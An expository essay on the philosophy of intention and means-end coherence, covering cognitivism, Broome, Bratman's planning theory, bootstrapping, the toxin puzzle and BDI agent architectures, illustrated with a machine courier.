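Some philosophers, known as cognitivists about instrumental rationality, think the courier's mistake lies in its beliefs. They start from a connection between intending to do something and expecting to do it. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". People also commonly express an intention by saying "I am going to", which sounds like a prediction. If intending involves believing, perhaps means-end coherence follows from the ordinary requirement that our beliefs fit together. We would then need one set of basic norms instead of two, an advantage that Ratoff (2023) calls parsimony in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*.

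In the version that Gilbert Harman began to develop in 1976, an agent that intends to do something believes that it will do it. The courier therefore believes:

1. I will be at the clinic by noon.
2. I will be at the clinic by noon only if I intend to board the ferry.

These entail:

3. I intend to board the ferry.

Rationality requires us to believe such obvious consequences of our beliefs or give up one of the premises, a requirement philosophers call closure. If the courier drops the first belief, it also drops its intention to arrive by noon, since the intention involves the belief. If it drops the second, it is no longer committed to boarding the ferry. So far the argument reproduces the wide-scope requirement, except that believing one intends to board isn't the same as intending to board.

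David Velleman goes further than Harman and treats practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning. On his early account, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, helped by a general desire to know what one is doing. The courier expects to take the ferry, and does so because it wants to make sense of its own actions. Bratman objects that, on this account, too many beliefs would motivate action. I may expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word, but my desire to know what I am doing doesn't seem to move me to do either.

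R. Jay Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* (2001) uses a weaker premise, that whoever intends an end believes it to be *possible*. Wallace doesn't want to explain coherence by saying that whoever intends an end endorses it, because he is interested in "cleverness", his term for effectiveness in pursuing ends that one believes to be bad. A person who decides to smoke despite thinking that he shouldn't still has to find a lighter. Suppose the courier knows that it doesn't intend to board and believes that it can't arrive by noon without this intention. It should conclude that arriving by noon is impossible. But it intends to arrive by noon, so it also believes that doing so is possible, and its beliefs contradict each other.

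Wallace's premise avoids assuming that people expect to succeed, but Bratman points out that it can't explain why intentions must be consistent. A courier is irrational if it intends to take the bridge and also intends to take the ferry for the same crossing. On Wallace's premise, the courier believes that each route is possible, and those beliefs are consistent, so Wallace would need a separate explanation for the conflict. On Harman's premise, the courier believes that it will take the bridge and that it will take the ferry, which can't both be true of one crossing.

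Robert Binkley used an even weaker premise in 1965: someone who intends to do something doesn't believe that he *won't* do it. The courier knows that it doesn't intend to board, infers that it won't arrive by noon, and so can't go on intending to arrive by then. But this reasoning seems to support only giving up the delivery, not deciding to board. The courier has excellent evidence that it doesn't intend to board, so if it follows its evidence, it should conclude that it will fail and give up. That is a strange result when the ferry is still at the quay and the courier could simply decide to board.

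Ratoff's radical cognitivism treats all practical attitudes as beliefs, including desires, which most cognitivists accept are different from beliefs. On his view, the courier predicts from past experience that it will try to bring about a certain outcome, and this prediction is its intention. It then infers what would most likely cause that outcome, and this inference is its means-end reasoning. Not every prediction about one's own behaviour counts as an intention. You may have good evidence that you will offend your host at a party, but this doesn't give you a reason to offend him. Ratoff (2024) again defends the idea that intentions are beliefs about what one will do. The 2023 paper assumes that intending entails believing and leaves other cognitivists to defend this premise, so it gives no new answer to the case of an agent that intends to do something but doubts that it will.

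### Broome and valid inference

Broome's account also draws on logic, but an intention takes the place that a belief would have in ordinary reasoning. In *Practical reasoning*, Broome (2002) holds that practical reasoning ends in an intention and is correct when the contents of the agent's attitudes form a valid inference. The courier intends to be at the clinic by noon and believes that it will be there by noon only if it boards the ferry. The contents of these attitudes are "I will be at the clinic by noon" and "I will be at the clinic by noon only if I board the ferry", which together entail "I will board the ferry". The courier reasons correctly if it forms an intention with that content.

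The same argument would be valid if the courier merely believed all three statements, but its attitude towards them would be different. To believe something is to take it to be true, whereas to intend it is to aim to make it true. When the courier reasons practically, it extends its aim of making the premise true to the conclusion.

Aristotle is often read as holding that practical reasoning ends in an action rather than an intention. As Brunero explains in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, critics point to cases in which something interferes with the action but the reasoning is not at fault. If the courier decides to board and the ramp jams, its reasoning was still successful. Broome therefore holds that practical reasoning ends in an intention, which is as far as reasoning alone can take an agent.

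Validity isn't enough, though. "I will remove the tooth" and "I will remove the tooth only if I cause pain" entail "I will cause pain", but the dentist needn't intend to cause pain. Broome and other philosophers have made this point, and the rule must cover only means that the agent believes it must intend. The account also fits necessary means best. On a calm day the courier can take either route, so it can't validly infer from its end that it will take the ferry. Broome accepts that deductive logic won't cover such cases and looks instead for a principle about the best means relative to the end. This gap is substantial because most everyday planning involves choosing between several means.

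Broome gave belief a larger role in 2009, when he suggested that someone who *believes that he intends* to do something believes that he will do it. This is more cautious than Harman's premise, because it leaves out intentions that a person doesn't know he has. But it still implies that people who know what they intend to do expect to do it.

### Intending while doubting

Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop but, knowing how absent-minded he is, doesn't believe he will. Davidson had already described a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet, but if it is, he may well be making ten copies intentionally. Kieran Setiya imagines a patient recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic. The patient may clench it intentionally without believing he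 is doing so.

These cases threaten cognitivism because an agent can doubt that it will succeed and still be means-end incoherent. Suppose the courier sets out late and thinks it has a 40% chance of catching the ferry, but still intends to catch it. Suppose it also believes that it must book a space by phone now, and that it won't book one unless it intends to. The courier would then be incoherent if it didn't intend to book. But it doesn't believe that it will catch the ferry, so Harman's argument lacks its first premise.

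Harman and Velleman reply that in such cases the agent intends only to *try*. This works well for the video-game player who aims at two targets knowing that he can't hit both. It is less convincing for the courier, which won't have done what it intended if it tries and misses the ferry. The reply is also awkward when the agent doubts that it will even try, as a forgetful person might who intends to post some bills on the way to work but may go past the postbox without thinking of them.

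Setiya suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes an agent more confident than it would otherwise be. This accommodates the doubting courier, but it weakens the argument for coherence. Suppose the courier is 40% confident of catching the ferry and certain that it will do so only if it intends to book. By the laws of probability, it must be at least 40% confident that it intends to book, but it can be that confident without intending to book. If it is certain that it doesn't intend to book, it must also be certain that it will miss the ferry, which conflicts with having become more confident of catching it. So on an account based on degrees of belief, the courier is at fault only if it knows its own intentions.

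Others think the carbon-copier does have the relevant belief, because he knows that he *is making* ten copies. Someone can be doing something without going on to finish it, just as he can be crossing a road even if a car is about to hit him. This may well be right about actions already under way, but it is harder to apply to the courier before it has set off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders treat the contents of intentions for the future as unfinished in the same way.

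Before the courier chooses between two equally good routes, it has no more evidence that it will take the ferry than that it will take the bridge. If choosing the ferry consists partly in coming to believe that it will take the ferry, the courier seems to form a belief without sufficient evidence. Grice called this "licensed wishful thinking". He thought people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know about their abilities, so the state of the will can't itself contain the belief.

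Harman and Velleman answer that we may form a belief without prior evidence if we know that forming it will make it true and give us the evidence. Critics compare this to a man at the edge of a chasm who could leap it if he believed he could. He has no evidence of his ability, and it is doubtful that he can rationally adopt the belief just because it would help him across. Setiya replies that knowing how to perform an action exempts the intention from the usual demand for evidence. The courier knows how to take a ferry, but the man may not know how to leap a chasm. This reply makes the belief easier to defend, but it doesn't show that every intention includes such a belief.

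### Being wrong about what one intends

Bratman thinks cognitivism would fail even if every intention did involve a belief, because agents can be mistaken about their own intentions. Suppose the courier remembers yesterday's decision to board and takes it for today's. It believes that it will be at the clinic by noon, that it will be there only if it intends to board, and that it intends to board. These beliefs are coherent, but the courier has made no decision about boarding today and does not intend to board. It is therefore means-end incoherent, even though it has drawn every conclusion that closure requires.

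One reply is that believing one intends something is enough to intend it. This is hard to accept, since people can be wrong about their other attitudes. Setiya instead argues that a false belief about one's own intentions is itself a failure of theoretical rationality. But false beliefs aren't usually irrational, and someone who trusts a clear but mistaken memory may not be at fault. Wallace's account faces a similar problem, because it assumes an agent who doesn't intend the means knows this. He concedes that people needn't be aware of everything they don't intend, but thinks rationality may require this awareness when someone is pursuing an end and needs a particular means.

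Wallace's reply is the most plausible because it requires self-knowledge only where self-knowledge is useful. But self-knowledge seems to be useful here for a practical reason. The courier needs to know whether it has settled on boarding because, if it hasn't, it still has something to do. If this is why the special requirement of self-knowledge exists, cognitivists are using the needs of planning to explain a norm of belief, when they had hoped to do the reverse.

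People can also fail to notice an intention they have. In another of Bratman's cases, you have decided to go shopping on Thursday instead of Friday but have temporarily forgotten the change. You intend to go on Thursday, but you believe you intend to go on Friday, and you may not believe you will go on Thursday. Broome's amended premise allows for this case because it applies only to intentions you believe you have. But means-end coherence applies to the forgotten intention too, so the amended premise can't explain the whole requirement.

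Cognitivists also need to explain why beliefs have to fit together. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, grants that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, but says that this creates no special problem while we don't know which belief is mistaken. An author may believe every claim in her book and also believe, as she says in the preface, that the book contains some errors. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but many philosophers don't think she is irrational.

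### Coherence without cognitivism

If means-end coherence isn't a requirement on belief, what makes the courier's combination of attitudes irrational? Some philosophers think we don't need a separate requirement of coherence, because incoherent attitudes always include one that goes against the agent's reasons. But each attitude can be permissible by itself. Suppose the courier is permitted to deliver a second parcel today but doesn't have to. Its reasons may permit it to intend to deliver the parcel, to believe correctly that this requires it to intend to turn left now, and not to intend to turn left. It still shouldn't do all three at once. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that keeping an intention one won't carry out risks wasting resources, so there is a reason against the combination.

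John Brunero's book *Instrumental Rationality* (2020) defends means-end coherence as a genuine requirement that we can't replace with a list of requirements on particular attitudes. Brunero starts from the idea that a belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. Suppose the courier intends to arrive by noon and believes it will do so only if it intends to board, but it doesn't intend to board. If its belief is true, it won't arrive by noon. So either its belief is false or its intention will fail. According to Brunero, intention has an aim of its own, "controlled action", which can explain the requirements on intention just as the aim of truth can explain some requirements on belief.

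This explanation handles both of Bratman's difficult cases. A courier that doubts it will catch the ferry still has an intention that is bound to fail if its belief about the booking is true and it doesn't intend to book. So does a courier that wrongly thinks it has already decided to board. But the explanation can't rest only on the fact that some attitudes can't all succeed, because the same is true of the author who expects errors in her book, and she seems rational. Brunero needs the aim of controlled action to explain why an agent should avoid the courier's combination of attitudes in particular.

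In a 2021 book, Alex Worsnip looks instead at how an agent would react if it were fully aware of its attitudes. Suppose the courier notices that it doesn't intend to board and that it believes it therefore won't reach the clinic by noon. If it isn't disposed to change anything, we may well doubt that it still intends to be there by noon. On Worsnip's view, having this disposition is part of having the intention, and attitudes are incoherent when an agent fully aware of them would tend to change at least one.

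Stephen Finlay and Wooram Lee think that clear-eyed incoherence of this kind is impossible, so no requirement can forbid it, because an agent must be able to violate a real requirement. Worsnip can reply that a disposition needn't always show itself. The courier may be distracted by a message from the depot, or may not yet have connected its intention with its belief. It can then sit in the car park intending to arrive by noon but not intending to board, even though it would give up the intention to arrive by noon or form one to board if it stopped to think.

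## Does having a plan give an agent a reason to carry it out?

The courier in the car park can make its plans coherent by deciding to board the ferry or by giving up on delivering by noon. The clinic needs the medicine, which is a good reason to board. It is less clear whether the courier has a further reason to board just because it has decided to make the delivery.

### Plans that aren't worth carrying out

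In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, Stephen White uses a pointless plan to illustrate the bootstrapping objection, which Bratman first raised in 1981. White imagines deciding to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. He would have to tear up the tiles, turn them and stick them down again. If intending an end gave him a reason to take the means, he would have a reason to take each of these steps. But the steps together make up the whole project, so he would have given himself a reason to rotate the tiles merely by deciding to do it.

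One reply is that White does have a reason to tear up the tiles, but a weak one that the trouble and expense easily outweigh. White answers with an argument that doesn't rely on our reaction to the case. When we decide whether to adopt an end, we compare it with the alternatives, including the means each would require. If intending an end strengthened our reasons for the means, it would therefore strengthen the case for the end too. We would then have to know which end we had chosen before we could compare them, but the choice is supposed to result from the comparison.

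A natural alternative is that reasons for the means come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old mainly to stop the crying. She has a reason to buy food for the child, even though feeding the child properly isn't one of her ends. But a would-be murderer has no reason to buy poison, however firmly he intends to use it. Raz's "facilitative principle", which doesn't depend on our intentions, is that when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow any one of the possible plans that would enable us to do it.

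### Choosing between good ends

White thinks that leaving intentions out creates the opposite problem. In his example, he has a free afternoon and can either visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worthwhile, but he only has time for one. Visiting Gilly requires crossing the river, so if reasons come only from the value of ends, he has a reason to cross. But if he has decided to see the exhibition, crossing the river would be a waste of time.

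Niko Kolodny and John Brunero have suggested that the intention matters as evidence of what the agent will do. On Kolodny's principle, a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take any step that has some chance of helping to achieve it. The strength of the reason for the step depends on that chance and on the strength of the reason for the end. Someone who intends to see the Van Gogh is unlikely to end up at Gilly's house even if he crosses the river, so he has little reason to cross.

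White objects that this brings back a milder form of bootstrapping. Suppose Gilly is ill and would love a visit, so his reasons for seeing her have a strength of 10, while his reasons for seeing the exhibition have a strength of 6. He chooses the exhibition anyway. He now has a 90% chance of seeing it if he walks south, but only a 5% chance of going on to visit Gilly if he crosses the river. If we simplify Kolodny's principle to multiplying strength by probability, he has a reason of strength 5.4 to walk south and one of strength 0.5 to cross the river. By making the worse choice, he has made his reason to start carrying it out more than ten times as strong as his reason to start on the better one.

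Still, predictions about our own behaviour sometimes seem relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book but would probably never write the review if he accepted. He seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would write it. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees that imperfect agents should allow for their predictable failings, but distinguishes this from evading responsibility for what they do. Unlike Procrastinate, someone who prefers the exhibition to visiting Gilly isn't coping with a weakness. He can visit her if he decides to, so the low chance that he will is no excuse for not setting off.

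White's own proposal is that if someone has a reason to pursue an end, and a means is necessary for it, then he has a reason to take the means *in order to* achieve that end. The pleasure of seeing Gilly is a reason to walk north in order to visit her, not to walk north whatever he does next. White compares this to a nine o'clock meeting, which gives you a reason to reach the office just before nine. Anyone who does that also arrives before noon, but the meeting gives you no reason to arrive at eleven.

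The proposal fits the way we judge excuses. Suppose White can join an important protest or visit his mother in hospital, but can't do both. The conflict may help to justify skipping the protest to visit her, but not skipping it to watch *Seinfeld* at home. White also extends the proposal to means that aren't necessary. If he has a reason to thank a friend and could do so by taking the friend to dinner, he has a reason to book a table as part of that plan, even though he could have sent a card.

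Judith Jarvis Thomson's work suggests an objection. A doctor can relieve a dying patient's pain only with a lethal dose of a drug, and the patient wants it. Thomson thinks it would be absurd if the permissibility of giving the drug depended on whether the doctor secretly wanted revenge. White replies that the doctor has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain, whatever her actual motive. If she gives it out of revenge, she hasn't done what she had reason to do, although the patient still gets the drug. This reply is somewhat awkward, because the patient's pain seems to be a reason simply to give him the drug. But White's claim is about what her reasons support, so he doesn't have to say what she is permitted to do.

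The proposal explains why walking north is a mistake for someone on his way to the exhibition. It doesn't explain why he should keep going there, since at every corner he also has a good reason to turn round and visit Gilly. White assumes that the intention isn't open to reconsideration, so he needs a separate account of when it should be.

### Is there a reason to be coherent?

White's case also leaves open why incoherence is a fault. If he intended to rotate his tiles but never intended to lift one, his intentions would still be at fault, even though he would save himself a pointless job.

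Broome holds that means-end coherence is a strict requirement but doesn't give anyone a reason. An agent can rightly not do something it has a reason to do if other reasons outweigh that one, but a means-end incoherent agent always violates the requirement. Since the requirement has wide scope, an agent can satisfy it by giving up a bad end. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) agrees with Raz that adopting an end doesn't by itself give us a reason to pursue it.

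Raz argues that wide scope doesn't prevent bootstrapping if we have a *reason* to be coherent. The would-be murderer would have a reason to avoid intending the murder without intending to buy poison. He could comply with it either by giving up the murder or by deciding to buy the poison. Raz concludes that the man would have some reason to decide to buy it, which is the result that wide scope was supposed to avoid.

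This inference is questionable. Suppose you have a reason to post a letter. Posting it is one way to post or burn it, so you might seem to have a reason to post or burn it. If you did, then by Raz's reasoning you would have a reason to burn it. Raz accepts that he has to reject the step from a reason to post the letter to a reason to post or burn it. Broome's simpler solution is to deny that the requirement of coherence is a reason at all, but then it is hard to see why anyone should care about satisfying it.

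Kolodny thinks the requirement only seems to have authority. When we tell the courier that it would be irrational not to board, we are pointing out something it already believes it has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this account with a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up that intention. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. She is then no longer means-end incoherent, but it is hard for Kolodny to say that she has got anything right, because she is acting against her own view of her reasons.

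Raz also denies that we have a reason to be coherent, but he thinks incoherence shows that an agent isn't functioning properly. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but doesn't intend to make one. She may be better off without the car, but that would be luck, and the same defect could keep her from getting things she ought to have. Raz adds that someone who dithers may fail to adopt an end she knows she should adopt, just as she may fail to make the offer. Because the defect isn't specific to means, he calls instrumental rationality a myth.

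Raz does allow goals to affect our reasons in another way. Someone trying to run a marathon every day in August has a stronger reason to run one on the 20th than someone who is merely curious about what it feels like. But a goal has this effect only if it is worth pursuing, so White's decision about his tiles still gives him no reason to lift one.

Bratman at first defended the norms of planning mainly by appealing to the benefits of generally following them. But a reason to have a general disposition isn't automatically a reason to act on it every time. Bratman accepts in *Rational Planning Agency* that these benefits don't fully explain why the norms apply in a particular case. In later essays, collected in 2018, he adds that coherence is part of governing one's own life. If the courier intends to arrive by noon but won't do what it believes this requires, it isn't directing its own conduct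 on this occasion. Bratman holds that we have a reason to govern ourselves, and therefore a reason to be coherent each time.

Bratman argues in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* that the end of governing oneself over time is "rationally self-sustaining", so an agent who has this end can endorse it on reflection. This helps agents who already have the end more than it helps to persuade those who don't care about governing themselves. His view also faces a difficulty that Broome avoids. Reasons can be outweighed, so if self-governance only gives us a reason to be coherent, a strong enough opposing reason should make incoherence rational. A large enough prize may well make it *worth* being incoherent, but the attitudes still won't fit together. Bratman's appeal to self-governance is therefore better at explaining why coherence matters than why incoherence is always a fault.

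### When should an agent reconsider?

Governing oneself over time also takes some constancy, but circumstances change after a plan is made. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives the agent's view on present information. On his view, if that information turns out to be wrong, the agent has no general reason to act on the intention. Bratman thinks this underestimates how stable intentions should be. He imagines choosing the theatre over a piano concert and then finding that the theatre tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might still choose the theatre, and the effort would be wasted. Even if he switched, the gain might not be worth the effort. Similarly, a courier could save three minutes by changing roads but would need five minutes to work out the new route.

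Agents mostly decide by habit whether to reconsider a plan, and Bratman counts such a habit as reasonable if it can be expected to serve the agent's rational desires well enough in the long run. Suppose the courier gets 100 traffic alerts a year. Reconsidering its route takes four minutes each time, and a new route would save 20 minutes in ten of the cases. If the courier always reconsiders, it spends 400 minutes to save 200, so it does better to ignore the alerts. Bratman also counts the benefits of being predictable. The nurse, for example, will be more willing to leave her ward to meet a courier that seldom changes its plans.

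Bratman concludes that it is reasonable for the courier to act on its intention if the intention was reasonable to begin with and the courier has kept it through a reasonable habit. Acting on it can be reasonable even on the ten days when reconsidering would have saved time. This conclusion doesn't apply to the plan to rotate the tiles, because that intention was never reasonable.

But suppose that on one of those ten days the courier can see at once that the new route is 20 minutes faster. J. J. C. Smart raised a similar problem for the view that we should follow the moral rules with the best consequences. If breaking a promise to a dying man on a desert island would do more good than keeping it, someone who keeps it only because promise-keeping usually does good seems guilty of "superstitious rule-worship". The courier would likewise be worshipping its habit if it ignored the alert in order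 to save time, while knowing that this would waste time.

Bratman answers by restricting the habits to cases in which it isn't obvious to the agent that reconsidering would be worthwhile. If this is obvious, the agent has to reconsider, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement.

An agent might make its plans stable by valuing steadfastness. Howard Sobel suggests that people who care about keeping their word to themselves gain a new reason to carry out their decisions. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, objects with a variation on Bratman's drive to San Francisco. Suppose routes 101 and 280 are each worth 10 to the driver, and he picks 101. His steadfastness adds 2, making 101 worth 12. Before he has acted on his decision, he learns that a new section of road makes 280 worth 11. He would have chosen 280 if he had known, and he would lose nothing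 by changing his mind, but his steadfastness makes him stick with 101. Bratman's restriction gives the better result, because the driver can see that he should reconsider.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which an agent would profit from keeping to a plan that it will obviously do better to drop. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, and you will then be free not to drink. The contract forbids hypnosis, deliberate forgetting, and outside incentives such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

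Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. The possible results, in dollars, are:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| The money arrived | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The money didn't arrive | −10,000 | 0 |

At midnight, intending to drink and then drinking looks much better than turning down the offer, since it leaves you with $990,000 instead of nothing. But by the afternoon, drinking will cost you $10,000 whether or not the money has arrived. You can see this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it seems you can't form the intention to drink. You also can't plan to form it now and change your mind later, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink.

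The puzzle remains if the scanner makes mistakes. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, puts the accuracy of current lie detectors at 70% to 80%. If the scanner is right 75% of the time, intending to drink and then drinking has an expected value of $740,000 (0.75 × 1,000,000 − 10,000). Having no such intention and not drinking has an expected value of $250,000, since the scanner may wrongly detect an intention. The intention is worth having if the scanner's accuracy is above 50.5%, even if you have to drink. Wapner concludes that the action his model recommends is irrational, so a rational player can't use it.

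Kavka draws two conclusions. The first is that intentions are dispositions to act, which we base on our reasons for acting, rather than commands we can give ourselves at will. If they were such commands, you would only need to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. The second is that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers still disagree about exactly what prevents you from forming the intention.

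David Gauthier thinks it can be rational to drink. On his view, you may commit yourself to an action and afterwards consider only what is compatible with that commitment, even if another action would then be better for you, as long as you expect your life to go better if you make the commitment and act on it than it would have gone without it. Drinking meets this condition, because you end up with $990,000 and would have had nothing without the commitment. If you can see this at midnight, nothing seems to stop you from intending to drink.

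Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion from Bratman's own premises. If habits of not reconsidering are reasonable because they help us coordinate over time, you should have a habit that lets you coordinate with your future self and win the million. Bratman replies that this takes the defence of habits too far. In the afternoon it will be obvious that you would do better not to drink, so his restriction applies and you should reconsider.

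### Anticipated regret

The restriction seems to give the wrong result when an agent is tempted. Suppose the woman with the van resolves to be in bed by ten to catch an early ferry. At ten, as she knew she would, she prefers to watch another episode of a series. If she does whatever she ranks highest at the time, she will stay up. Philosophers call this policy sophistication if the agent also forms only intentions she expects to carry out while following it. A strongly resolute agent sticks to the ranking she had when she decided. She goes to bed on time, but MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) lecture notes compare her to a machine locked into its plan.

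Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* discusses a 1999 paper in which Bratman tries to find a middle way. He argues that, other things being equal, an agent should stick to her plan if, at its end, she would be glad she had and would regret it if she hadn't. The driver will be glad in the morning that she went to bed, and would regret staying up, so she should turn off the television. In the toxin case, you wouldn't regret not drinking the toxin, since you would have the million and your health. Bratman's condition therefore doesn't support drinking it, and if you know this at midnight, you still can't rationally form the intention to drink.

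Bratman later argued that a feeling the driver doesn't yet have can count against what she wants now because self-governing agents already care about how they will look back on what they do. Her concern about tomorrow's regret is part of her outlook tonight, so she can resist temptation without deferring to her earlier self. This is plausible if she has that concern. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, a 2010 article in *Ethics*, offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and replaces it with one about self-trust. On this account, when she looks back, it matters whether she could rely on her earlier decision, and she may be glad of the outcome without thinking that she could.

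Gauthier can point out that Bratman's agent goes without $990,000. Such offers are rare, but Mintoff thinks that ordinary agreements raise the same problem. Suppose a man offers you $30 now to mow his lawn during the ten weeks he will be away. You value the effort of all that mowing at $20, so you gain $10 if you agree and mow, and nothing if you refuse. Once he has paid you and left, you would be $20 better off if you didn't mow, and you may never see him again. But we wouldn't usually call you irrational for mowing. Gauthier can explain this, since your commitment left you better off than you would have been without it. If you care only about money and effort, you won't regret breaking the agreement, so Bratman needs another explanation. He can appeal to your promise, which gives you a reason to mow that has no counterpart in the toxin case.

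Mintoff takes an example from Sobel that involves no promise. Someone gives you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and he doesn't care whether you do it. It seems you could form this intention and then hand over the pencil. Kavka can accept that, because handing over a pencil is a slight bother, and he says only that you can't intend an action without a reason for it when you have *substantial* reasons against it.

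Sobel also suggests that some agents could make irrevocable decisions, ones they couldn't then fail to carry out. Such an agent could win the million. Mintoff objects that someone who can't do otherwise isn't acting intentionally when she drinks, so her drinking is neither rational nor irrational. The ability to make such decisions would be useful, but so would having only true beliefs, and we don't think rationality guarantees that. In the lawn case, a firm decision that you could still revoke if something relevant changed would work just as well and carry less risk.

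Mintoff rejects several other accounts of how intentions make actions rational and concludes that Gauthier's idea deserves a closer look. Gauthier holds that commitments provide reasons of their own, so he has to answer the bootstrapping objection. His condition deals with the tiles, because White's life wouldn't go better if he committed himself to rotating them. But drinking the toxin meets the condition, and Gauthier still has to explain how deciding last night to drink it can give you a reason to make yourself ill this afternoon, when the money is already in the bank.

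Bratman allows a different answer for someone designing a machine. A person who thinks about both her habits and her actions can't justify a habit by its results and then ignore an obviously better result when she acts. A designer only has to choose the habits that will work best over the machine's lifetime. If offers like the billionaire's were common, it could make sense to build a courier that carried out such plans even when dropping them would obviously be better, because that courier would form the intention at midnight and get the million.

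## What happened when the planning theory was built into software?

Someone who builds a machine courier has to decide in advance how readily it should reconsider its plans. Bratman took up this problem with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, soon after his 1987 book appeared. Their paper *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) starts from two research traditions that had each dealt with half of practical reasoning. Programs for automated planning searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, while decision theorists took the options as given and asked which was best. An agent has to do both, and the world may change while it is thinking. Most planning programs of the time ignored such changes and worked out a whole plan from a fixed starting point before carrying it out.

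### Filtering the options

The 1988 design uses an agent's existing plans to limit how much thinking it has to do. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and adopted plans separately. It also has a "plan library" of recipes for getting things done. The courier's two hundred routes to the island belong in this library, and only a route the courier has adopted counts as a plan.

Two components propose options. The means-end reasoner finds gaps in the agent's adopted plans and suggests ways to fill them. It can run at any time, but it must run when a plan is about to become means-end incoherent. The opportunity analyser suggests options when the agent notices a change in its environment, such as a sale on tyres.

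Each option then goes through a compatibility filter. The agent deliberates about the options that fit its existing plans, and adds the ones it chooses to those plans as new intentions. The filter saves effort only if checking an option takes much less computation than deliberating about it, so a designer may have to settle for a rough check, such as blocking any option that would require the agent to be in two places at once. A rough check is sometimes wrong. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans and "clogged" if it blocks options that would have fitted.

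A second mechanism, the filter override, runs alongside the first. It specifies when the agent will consider an option despite the conflict with its plan. Suppose the courier's override applies if an option would save at least half an hour or if someone is in danger. The tyre sale meets neither condition, so it stays blocked. If the courier passes an injured cyclist, stopping also conflicts with its plan, but the override makes it weigh stopping against driving on.

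Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a video display, assumes that the picture tube has burned out, and brings a new one. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. It reconsiders and turns the contrast up, which is far cheaper than replacing the tube. In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. After a complicated comparison, Rosie chooses the repair, which is slightly better than replacement. But it would have done better to fit the new tube without comparing the options and go on to its next job.

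In both versions Rosie is "cautious", meaning that it reconsiders when an incompatible option comes up, whereas a "bold" agent carries on with its plan. Suppose Rosie is bold instead. It finds a slightly better spare tube at the site but fits the one it brought without comparing them. Rosie should have compared them if that would have taken only a moment. But if the comparison would have kept Rosie from other important work, being bold was the better choice, even though Rosie fitted the inferior tube.

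No override can get all of these cases right, because an agent generally can't know whether deliberating will be worthwhile until it has deliberated. If it did know, as the paper points out in a footnote, it might as well just adopt the new option. A designer can only trade one kind of mistake for the other. When tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever an alternative to replacing one turns up, even though this will sometimes waste time. When two tubes differ very little, it should ignore the choice between them. The override is a mechanical version of Bratman's view that a planner should reconsider when doing so is obviously worthwhile, but the designer has to specify in advance what counts as obvious.

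### The control loop

The 1988 paper was a specification, not a finished program, and it left several procedures for others to work out, including how to detect threats to means-end coherence. Agents built along these lines became known as BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention, which Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states, respectively. The Procedural Reasoning System was one of the earliest working examples, according to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025).

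Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, set out the cycle that such an agent repeats. With the 1988 override added, it runs as follows:

1. Take in new information from the sensors.
2. Revise the agent's beliefs so that they don't conflict with this information.
3. Generate options in the light of the revised beliefs and the current intentions.
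4. Filter the options and adopt some of them as intentions. Consider an option that conflicts with current plans only if it triggers the override.
5. Select a plan for any intention that needs one.
6. Carry out the next action and return to step 1.

Suppose that at nine the courier intends to deliver the medicine by noon but hasn't decided how to cross. Its sensors show a light wind, so it believes the bridge is open. It generates two options, the bridge and the ferry, and both fit its plans. It chooses the bridge because it is quicker, finds a recipe for the route in its library, and sets off.

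At ten the radio reports that the wind has closed the bridge. The courier revises its beliefs and finds that its plan for crossing can't work. It drops that plan but keeps the intention to deliver by noon. Because that intention now lacks a means, the means-end reasoner runs again and produces the ferry as an option. The courier adopts it, takes a recipe from the library that includes buying a ticket and boarding by eleven, and turns round.

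A failed plan doesn't always leave a gap of this kind. Suppose the courier also planned to buy tyres on the way home, for no further purpose, and the garage sells out. None of its other plans depended on the tyres, so it doesn't have to find a substitute. If it still wants tyres, though, it may deliberate again when it learns of another sale.

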